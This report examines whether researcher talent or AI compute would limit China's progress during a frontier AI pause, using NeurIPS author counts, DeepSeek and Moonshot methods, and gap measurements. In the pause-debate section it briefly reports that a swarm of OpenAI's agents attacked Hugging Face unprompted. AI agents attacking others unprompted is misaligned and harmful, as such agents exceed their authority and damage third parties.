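# AI research talent or compute: what would limit China's progress during a frontier AI pause

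## What would limit a country that kept advancing during a pause?

A frontier AI pause is a deliberate halt to, or hard limit on, developing AI models more capable than the best existing ones. The idea has circulated since at least 2023. The companies with the strongest models are American, so one worry is that they would stop and China wouldn't. Chinese developers would then catch up with the American models and might surpass them. How fast they did so would depend mainly on their machine-learning researchers and the computing power of the AI chips those researchers could use. People disagree about which of the two would limit China more.

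### The scenario and its two phases

The holdout is the one state that keeps advancing after the leading developers stop. The paused frontier is the capability level at which those developers stopped. The holdout is in the catch-up phase until it reaches that level. It then enters the solo phase, in which it has no more advanced developer to learn from.

During the catch-up phase, the holdout is helped by knowing that models of the target strength are possible, and it may be able to use them. The most direct way is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers already do this. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train domestic competitors, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment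 notices and government documents.

Distillation is one of several ways Chinese models draw on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. They attribute the second part to smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice environments for reinforcement learning, espionage, the help that American models give to the people building Chinese ones, and returnees (researchers from China who studied or worked abroad and now work in China). They argue that anyone planning a slowdown should care less about today's gap than about what the gap would become once the leaders slowed. Theft could shorten the catch-up phase to almost nothing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford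 to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by distilling models, copying algorithmic secrets or stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In the solo phase, much of this help runs out. Smuggled chips still work and returnees keep their skills, but the holdout has no stronger model to distill and no rival's secrets worth copying. It has to find out for itself which ideas work, and spend resources on ones that fail.

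So the limiting input may differ between the phases. A follower can skip many experiments because others have already run them. It still needs enough chips to train a model of a known kind, and people with tacit knowledge, the know-how that passes through shared work and that nobody fully writes down. A country in the lead has to run the experiments itself, which takes chips, so chips may become the tighter limit in the solo phase. But researchers' judgment would also become more valuable if chips were scarce, because when a lab can run only a few experiments, each bad choice wastes a larger share of them.

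### Researchers, compute and the binding limit

Compute is the computing power of AI chips. A lab divides its compute among serving users, the final training run of a model (training compute), and the experiments that come before that run (research compute).

A typical experiment starts with a researcher's idea, such as a new way to filter the text a model learns from. The researcher trains two small models, one with the new filter and one without, and compares them. If the filter helps, the team repeats the test with larger models, where many promising ideas stop working. An idea that still works goes into the final training run. This process needs people to come up with ideas and interpret the results, and research compute to run the tests.

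People and experiments together produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, so a country can't simply buy it as a separate input. This progress also lets a lab do more with the chips it has. If its methods become twice as efficient, those chips can train a model that would earlier have needed twice as many.

Researchers vary widely in ability. People who count top talent define an elite researcher as someone who has had a paper accepted at a top conference such as NeurIPS, the large annual machine-learning meeting. This is easy to measure, but it only loosely reflects skill at building frontier models.

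The binding limit is the input of which a little more would speed progress most. The test is to imagine 10% more of each input in turn, holding the others fixed, and ask which change helps more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% more researchers would speed a lab up by 2% and 10% more research compute would speed it up by 6%. Compute is then the binding limit, even though extra researchers still help. An everyday case:

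If a bakery has ten bakers, one oven and a queue of unbaked loaves, it needs a second oven to produce more bread, because an eleventh baker would only lengthen the queue.

A lab limited by chips could become limited by talent if it bought enough chips, so the test describes a particular lab at a particular time. The test also leaves out cost and delay, which differ between finding 10% more chips and finding 10% more people who can run a frontier training effort. A government might sensibly work on the input that limits progress less if it is much easier to get.

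### Why China, and how far behind it is

China is the natural case because no other country outside the United States is as close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Its data show that American developers built every frontier model from 2023 through the end of 2025, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its annual AI Index that, as of March 2026, the top tier of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers, consisted of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI from the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek from China.

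The newest estimate, published on December 3, 2026, puts the best open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) about three months behind publicly available proprietary models (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). That open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The first publicly available proprietary model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led overall with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

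Other measurements put the gap wider. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its own set of tests before seeing results and included some that are not public. A selection of its scores, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison, shows where the gap opens up:

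| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Moving software tools to another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

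CAISI combined such scores into one number per model using a method from exam design. Each model gets a capability level and each task a difficulty level, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

The same split between public and private tests appears in *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks. It found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models toward tests they can see, and that public questions leak into training data. Results on private tests are therefore better evidence of what a model can do on unfamiliar work.

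The measured lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across all subjects for open-weight models since January 2026. Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Alibaba, for instance, has offered its Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and if a closed Chinese model is the country's best, measuring only open models overstates China's lag. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, only because time had passed.

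Other estimates put the gap near zero. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, gave about 3% in October. These percentages can mislead because such rating scales have no natural zero. On Arena in March, Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba 1,449. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 54-point lead means winning about 58% of votes, which is a real but modest preference. Votes on individual answers also probably reveal little about long technical tasks, where CAISI found the widest differences.

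Three to eight months is a fair summary of China's lag in late 2026, with the upper end more plausible for the software work that AI research consists of. That range is also a first guess at how long the catch-up phase would last, because a follower that stays six months behind is advancing as fast as the leader and would draw level about six months after the leader stopped.

The guess could be too low. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and a holdout can't distill a model that nobody offers for use. American progress has also sped up during 2026, partly because AI systems now help with the research, so the most recent months of the lead may include more progress than earlier ones and take a follower longer to cover.

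### Where the pause debate stands

No country has paused frontier AI development. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) says both the American and Chinese governments have voiced concern about AI's risks. The sharper disagreement in late 2026 is between people who want to slow frontier development and people who want to stop it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development. In September, he gave two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then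 seek coordination with authoritarian ones. By pacing, he does not mean halting training. He thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls going further, to a stop or a pause, "both infeasible and undesirable". It argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that AI can be built safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei wants talks with China about AI safety while the United States maintains its export controls on advanced chips.

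The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this falls well short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. The disagreement stems from how long safety will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead. The group's modeling also suggests that milder measures have little effect. Anthropic had delayed a major training run by six weeks, and the model's median estimate of the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three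 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

Both positions depend on a guess about how fast China would advance. Amodei's objection to a full stop is strongest if China could soon pass the paused frontier on its own, and much weaker if China would stall there. In the AI Futures Project's fallback plan, the slowest safe pace for the United States is the one that keeps it ahead of a racing China, so the United States could be far more cautious if China lacked a vital input.

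### The answers on offer

One answer is that compute would be the limit. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, at roughly nine to one, rather than a lead of a few months in research. Another is that talent would be the limit, because chips are of little use without the small number of people who know how to turn them into a frontier model. A third is that compute and talent must grow together, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and without good researchers the chips would be used to test poor ones. How far this is true depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The last is that talent would depend on compute once AI systems do the research, because a country with more chips could run more AI researchers.

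## How many machine-learning researchers does China have?

Nobody keeps a register of machine-learning researchers, so people estimate their number by taking published papers and looking up where each author is now. The result depends heavily on which papers they use. On the broadest counts, China has either slightly fewer researchers than the United States or more than three times as many. China overtook the United States in elite researchers sometime between 2022 and 2025.

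### The Carnegie China study

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the think tank Carnegie China published the most detailed count in September 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* They started with the 2025 NeurIPS conference, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Authors submit papers through the website OpenReview, where they enter their own career histories. To help process these histories, Ma and Yang used AI coding tools, and they had people check the results (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang could trace 10,280 authors from first degree to current workplace.

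Each of those authors has a country of work, where their current company or university is, and a country of origin, where they earned their first degree. The table gives the main results. The decimals come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and a Korean newspaper report, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
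| Elite researchers working in the US | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Elite researchers with a first degree from China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Elite researchers with a first degree from the US | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Graduates of Chinese universities who work in China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Graduates of Chinese universities who work in the US | 31.8% | 21.2% |

Ma and Yang traced 4,174 of the 2025 NeurIPS authors to China and 3,514 to the United States. Every other place had far fewer, including continental Europe (706), South Korea (487) and the United Kingdom (312). If the authors they couldn't trace were distributed in the same way, about 10,400 of that year's NeurIPS authors worked in China and about 8,800 in the United States.

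The American share fell, but the number of elite researchers in the United States almost certainly rose. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, less than half the 2025 figure. If the number of authors grew in step with the papers, the American group grew by around 60% while the Chinese group more than tripled. (This also means that "elite" covers many more people than it did three years earlier.)

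Only 118 of the 4,174 researchers in China had taken their first degree in another country, compared with 2,300 of the 3,514 in the United States. The study's figures imply that about 1,250 of those 2,300 came from Chinese universities. China trains so many elite researchers that it still has more than the United States, even though 1,847 of its graduates, almost a third, worked abroad.

### Why figures for the same year disagree

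The Carnegie study continues a project by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's first study (2019) covered the 2018 conference and found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work and about 25% of the work in the tier below. MacroPolo then ran fuller counts for two later conferences. According to its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022.

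Those counts used small samples, because researchers had to look up each author on LinkedIn and personal websites. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives 675 authors from 175 papers for 2019 and 867 authors from 186 papers for 2022, with a margin of error of seven percentage points in 2022. A rise of 18 points is too large to be sampling noise. A difference of one or two points between publications means nothing. (The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later used the 2019 sample to check how many US-based Chinese researchers had gone home.)

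The 2022 column in the Carnegie study can't come from MacroPolo's sample alone. It includes 1,460 graduates of Chinese universities, which is more people than MacroPolo sampled in total. If those graduates were 46.3% of the group, the whole group was about 3,150. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites MacroPolo's older finding that 38% of top researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie figures imply shares of about 32% in 2022 and 36% in 2025. Comparing MacroPolo's 38% with Carnegie's 36% would therefore wrongly suggest that American dependence on Chinese graduates had fallen, when Carnegie's own figures imply a rise of about four points.

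For 2025 the main disagreement is between Carnegie and *The Economist*, which used the same conference. *The Economist* counted only first authors, by where they worked, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which reproduces its chart. The first author usually did most of the work and is often a doctoral student. *The Economist* counted 2,152 first authors in China and 1,810 in the United States, or 37% and 31% of the 5,823 accepted papers. Both shares are lower than Carnegie's, but China's figure is 19% higher than the United States' in both counts.

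That agreement is reassuring because the Carnegie sample isn't random. It covers only the 40% of authors with complete career histories on OpenReview, and nobody knows how the rest differ. China leads by 660 people within the sample, so a US lead of just over four percentage points among the 15,397 authors left out would make the two countries level. A first-author count needs only a current workplace, so missing career histories can't distort it, and it also puts China ahead by the same ratio.

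*The Economist* and Carnegie also differ on how many of the 2025 authors started out in China. *The Economist* found 51%, while Carnegie found 57%. Sampling error can't explain a six-point gap in a group of 10,000, so it probably comes from who fills in a complete profile and which authors each team included.

Some groups count institutions instead of people. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) collected the affiliations on every accepted paper and concluded that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field. MacroPolo ranked institutions by splitting each paper equally among its authors, so a paper by one person at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at Stanford gave each university half a point. Under this method, a paper with ten authors counts the same as a paper with two, whereas in a count of people it counts five times as much.

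The first degree is a proxy for origin. A Chinese citizen who went to Berkeley at 18 counts as American, and a Malaysian who studied in Hong Kong counts as Chinese, because MacroPolo included Hong Kong in China. Miscounting Chinese researchers as foreign is probably the more common error, given how many Chinese teenagers study abroad. If so, the proxy understates how many elite researchers are Chinese, though it doesn't affect the count of how many work in each country.

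### Counting beyond the elite

NeurIPS authors are a small part of the field. Dongbi, a Chinese data company, and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) counted the people who wrote 96,961 AI papers from 2015 to 2024. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the two organizations found about 52,000 AI researchers in China, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015, and more than 63,000 in the United States.

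Digital Science, a research-data company, gets a very different ratio, with 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* article by Ma.

| Who counts as a researcher | Counted by | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 author with a traceable career | Carnegie Endowment | 4,174 | 3,514 |
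| First author of a NeurIPS 2025 paper | *The Economist* | 2,152 | 1,810 |
| Author of a selected AI paper, 2015–2024 | Dongbi and UNIDO | about 52,000 | about 63,000 |
| Active AI researcher | Digital Science | about 51,000 | about 14,000 |

The two broad counts nearly agree for China but differ by a factor of more than four for the United States. The time window may explain part of this gap. Someone who published in 2017 and then joined a company that keeps its work secret is still in a ten-year count, but would drop out of a count of active researchers. That has probably happened more often in the United States, where the companies with the strongest models are. The two organizations also chose different papers, which could explain much of the gap. The figure of 14,000 looks far too low for the number of people in the United States who could do AI research.

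One widely quoted ranking omits China. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes the United States as home to the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far". The figures come from Zeki, a talent analytics firm that, according to ThePrint, tracks people outside China. Zeki's count of 220,520 American authors and inventors also uses a much looser definition than any in the table.

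The number of researchers in China depends on whether they are counted by where they work or where their employer is based. Dongbi found that 714 of Microsoft's 2,461 AI researchers were in China. MacroPolo recorded both the country where a person worked and the country of the employer's headquarters, so those 714 would count towards China by the first measure and the United States by the second. For a pause, the place of work seems the better guide, because researchers in Beijing could change employers much more easily than countries.

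### The pipeline

China's future researchers come from a large pool of science and engineering students. Its universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The same article cites *The Economist*'s finding that nine of the ten universities where the most 2025 NeurIPS authors earned their first degrees were Chinese. Tsinghua produced 4% of the authors, while MIT, the leading American university by this measure, produced 1%.

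More of these graduates now stay in China at each later stage of their careers. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, using data from *The Economist*, reports that about three-fifths of them did their postgraduate study in China and nearly 70% were still in the country in 2025, more than twice the share in 2019. The Carnegie Endowment suggests this is because China's AI industry offers more jobs and American visa rules have tightened, especially for Chinese graduate students in technical subjects.

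The number of doctorates has grown even faster. The *China AI Atlas*, an online data project, covers Chinese-affiliated researchers who have published at NeurIPS or two similar conferences, ICML and ICLR, since 2020. It infers that 16 of them finished a PhD in 2000, 164 in 2015 and 1,480 in 2025. These totals include people who studied abroad, but the number with Chinese doctorates also rose, from double digits in the early years to hundreds a year recently.

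The ninefold rise in ten years overstates the true growth. Someone who finished in 2000 appears only if they were still publishing at these conferences two decades later, and by then many in the older cohorts had become managers, changed field or retired. Recent cohorts have not had time to shrink in this way. The rise is too large for attrition to explain all of it, but it doesn't measure how fast Chinese PhD programmes grew.

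The headline comparison is also less favourable to China than it looks, because China's workforce is young. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. Carnegie kept MacroPolo's rule of classifying researchers by current affiliation, so a doctoral student at Tsinghua counts as working in China. If those student shares also hold for the Carnegie sample, about 2,100 people in China and 2,500 in the United States had finished their studies, and the United States was still ahead in 2025 among that group.

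How much to discount students depends on when a pause begins and how long it lasts. Students already do much of the hands-on research in university labs, and companies hire them as interns, but they have less experience of large projects, which is where tacit knowledge comes from. If a pause started today and China needed to catch up within a year, the American lead in experienced people would matter more. If the solo phase lasted five years, most of today's students would be working researchers for most of that time, and China has more of them than the United States.

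### What conference papers miss

The biggest omission is unpublished work. Frontier companies keep their best training methods secret, so a researcher who spends three years on them may have no conference papers. Changes in the Carnegie study's ranking of institutions suggest that this omission is significant. In 2022 Google ranked first, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google had fallen to seventh and the other nine places were held by universities, led by Peking University and Tsinghua. Growth at universities explains some of this change, but the American companies probably also published less of their work, since they are unlikely to have lost their research staff during an AI boom.

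This omission makes the United States look weaker than it is. Chinese companies keep secrets too, but some of their leading teams publish at the conference. KrASIA mentions a top paper led by a researcher on the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models. A Chinese frontier researcher is therefore probably more likely to appear in the data than an American one.

People inside frontier labs may also have different backgrounds from conference authors. *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, well below the 36% with Chinese first degrees among elite researchers in the United States. Half of the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. 凤凰网 reports the figures for both companies. Because the two differ so much, conference data is a poor guide to who works at any particular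 lab.

Engineers are mostly missing as well. Training a large model takes people who keep thousands of chips working together, write fast low-level code and clean data, but few of them write papers. Ma and Yang's sample may exclude even more of them, because it includes only authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories are both known, and some good engineers never went to graduate school. MacroPolo acknowledged a debate over whether a country gains more from many less specialized engineers or a few elite researchers, but took no side. Leaving out engineers could bias the comparison in either direction. Counting competent programmers would favour China, which produces far more engineering graduates, while counting people who have run the very largest training jobs would favour the United States, because American companies have had more chips to run them on.

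NeurIPS accepts papers on every branch of machine learning, including many that have little to do with large language models. Dongbi found that China published 40.8% more papers than the United States on computer vision and 50.1% more on knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items. So a count of all AI authors probably overstates China's advantage in the people a frontier lab would want to hire. Ma and Yang defend their choice of conference by noting that its authors work on model capabilities, computational efficiency and compression, among other things. Work on efficiency and compression would be especially useful to a country short of chips.

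Skills also carry over between fields. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing developed residual networks for recognizing images, and nearly every generative model now uses the idea. (Kaiming He has since moved to MIT and Google DeepMind, so the example illustrates emigration as much as talent.) But changing fields usually means joining a company that has the chips, and Dongbi found that fewer than 15% of Chinese university researchers had ties to industry, compared with 37% at Carnegie Mellon.

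Most of these corrections favour the United States, which may well still have more people capable of frontier work. But this comparison matters less to China's progress than whether China has enough people for a serious effort, which doesn't take very many. The Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers. If only half of the roughly 10,400 NeurIPS authors in China were useful for building frontier models, they could fill 14 teams of that size. China therefore has plenty of researchers, and any talent shortage would have to be in particular skills.

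## How good are China's researchers at building frontier models?

China's best teams can train models with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they have invented some methods that other labs use. It is much harder to tell whether they are as good as American teams at working out what to try next, because labs publish little that would show this.

### What building a frontier model takes

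A good conference paper needs a new idea and a convincing test of it, often on a small model. Building a frontier model is mostly a matter of making hundreds of known methods work together in one very long run on thousands of chips, so someone can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its latest models, describes the work in unusual detail. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time. In its mixture-of-experts design, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describe similar work at Moonshot. The table's examples come from these three accounts. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured how much of each skill people can pick up by reading.

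| Skill | Example from a Chinese lab | Can people learn it from papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a large run stable | DeepSeek stopped sudden jumps in V4's error rate | Known fixes, yes; diagnosing a new fault, mostly no |
| Engineering chip clusters | Moonshot wrote its own code for spreading K3's experts across chips | Partly, especially when labs release the code |
| Preparing data | DeepSeek filtered templated and auto-generated pages out of V4's training text | In outline; labs seldom publish full recipes |
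| Reinforcement learning | Moonshot trained K3 on tasks in 51 million small virtual machines | The algorithms, yes; designing good tasks, much less |
| Choosing experiments | Moonshot tested whether K2 needed as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3 | Very little, because papers mostly leave out what failed |

DeepSeek-V3 had 128 attention heads, which are parallel units that relate each token to earlier ones. Moonshot found that going from 64 heads to 128 would improve K2's prediction error by only 0.5–1.2% while increasing the computation needed to run it on long inputs by 83%, so it kept 64. Other labs can now use the published result without repeating the experiment, but to choose well, Moonshot first had to suspect that a successful rival's design was wasteful.

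Keeping training stable also depends partly on experience. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, should fall throughout training, but sometimes it suddenly jumps. When this happened to V4, DeepSeek's engineers restarted from a saved copy of the model, but the jumps returned. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse.

DeepSeek's researchers found two fixes. One was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed in step. This added about 20% to running time, but they switched it on only after a jump. The other, which they took from an OpenAI publication, was to cap certain values inside the experts. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why either works. Anyone can now copy both fixes, but reading the report would help only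 a little with a fault that nobody has described.

DeepSeek understands another of its stabilizing methods much better. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running total. V4 has four parallel totals, an earlier idea called hyper-connections, and mixes them at every layer:

X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

X holds the four totals, F is the layer's own computation, A and C control what goes into and out of the layer, and B mixes the totals. If B amplified the signal by 10% at each of V4-Pro's 61 layers, the signal would grow more than 300-fold. DeepSeek therefore requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. Such a matrix can average the totals but can't amplify them. The product of two such matrices has the same property, so repeated mixing can't amplify the totals however many layers the model has. A competent engineer could learn all of this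 from the paper.

### The people behind DeepSeek

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution and Emerson Johnston of Stanford, is the most detailed study of a Chinese frontier lab's staff. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to look up the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution published their update, which added two more papers, in June 2026.

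| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation, past or present | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In their policy brief *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Stanford HAI, 2025), Zegart and Johnston conclude that the public debate about DeepSeek neglected talent, focusing more on the company's data and computing power than on its people. They argue that export controls and investment in compute can't fully answer the challenge.

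The study is good evidence that China can staff a frontier lab largely from its own universities. But the share of homegrown researchers fell slightly over the year, while the share with American ties rose.

The citation figures are weaker evidence. DeepSeek's R1 paper, released in January 2025, has about 200 authors, and every citation of it counts for each of them, so one famous paper can raise the median citation count by hundreds without anyone becoming a better researcher. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that the rise partly reflects how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's 2025 work, and its update also used a stricter rule for including authors.

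The 2025 figures are a cleaner measure because Zegart and Johnston collected them a month after R1 came out. They judged many of DeepSeek's central contributors to be better published and more consistently cited than the 265 people listed on the report for OpenAI's o1 model. But the median OpenAI author had 338 citations, and the median DeepSeek author had 249. DeepSeek has the higher median only if its core group of 31, with a median of 501, is compared with OpenAI's full list.

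Not everyone in the pool is a researcher. About a quarter of the contributors to DeepSeek-V3 worked in data annotation, business or compliance. Some of the career histories also appear to belong to other people. The American institutions on the list include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, which are unlikely places for so many language model developers to have worked. A catalogue can easily merge two people whose names look the same in Latin letters. Such errors would inflate the authors' citation counts and foreign ties, so the homegrown share may be higher than 53.5%.

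DeepSeek is only one lab, and people study it because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about China's researchers as a whole. To show that talent explains its success, Zegart and Johnston would need to compare it with labs that had similar staff but different amounts of compute. DeepSeek also had a lot of chips. Its widely quoted training cost of $6 million covered only V3's final run, and their study cites expert estimates that its compute really cost nearly half a billion dollars. DeepSeek's success therefore doesn't show that talent matters more than compute.

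### Methods that came from Chinese labs

Rivals use DeepSeek's attention methods, which is better evidence of the team's quality than citations are. An ordinary model stores a key and a value for each earlier token. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information to pass on. This cache grows with every token and fills up the chips' memory.

In May 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token and recovers the keys and values from it. According to DeepSeek's own results, which Zegart and Johnston cite, the cache was 93.3% smaller than in the company's previous large model, and the new model could produce text up to 5.76 times as fast. Training also cost 42.5% less, though most of that saving probably came from switching to a mixture of experts. Moonshot, a direct competitor, used the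 method in its K2 model.

V4 goes further by storing fewer entries. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use every entry. With a million earlier tokens, the first type has 250,000 entries to select from and the second has about 7,800. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because the exact wording of nearby text often matters. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. Lower-precision numbers contribute to the savings, which are smaller for short texts.

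DeepSeek's best-known contribution to reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Correct attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. A common older method trains a second large network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

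DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples. The model learned to reason well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the team first trained the model on some examples. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning. OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible but hadn't published its training method, so DeepSeek had to work out its own. Researchers elsewhere then adopted DeepSeek's method.

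Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is one example. Most of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the cache that grows with each token with a fixed-size table of numbers. In each head, the table is 128 by 128, or 16,384 numbers. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, an ordinary head would store that many numbers after 64 tokens.

A small table fills up quickly, so for each new token the model computes what the table already returns for that token's key and writes in only the difference from the token's value. Older contents also fade. *Kimi Linear*, an earlier Moonshot report, describes the method as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, a design by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, with finer control over this fading. In the report's tests, a model combining the method with some ordinary attention layers outperformed one using ordinary attention throughout.

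Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports an overall gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over K2. Scaling efficiency here means how much a model improves for a given amount of compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The new attention method accounts for only part of the gain, because Moonshot also changed how layers draw on earlier layers, made the mixture of experts sparser and improved its data. European academics, including Frank Hutter and Volkan Cevher, have built on the attention method in *Complex KDA* (2026).

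Ideas have travelled in both directions between China and the United States. Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States introduced Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters that helps it learn more from each training token. At K2's scale, Muon made some attention scores explode. Moonshot added a step that limits them, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. DeepSeek later used Muon for V4. Much of the best Chinese work similarly improves a published idea and makes it work on a very large model. Most good American work also builds on published ideas. But nobody outside the leading American companies knows how much of the Chinese work those companies use or had already discovered privately.

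### Why experience of large runs may matter

Much of what people learn from large training runs may be tacit knowledge. In the classic study of such knowledge, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that some of what weapons designers know exists only in people, so if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear bombs, their successors would partly have to reinvent them.

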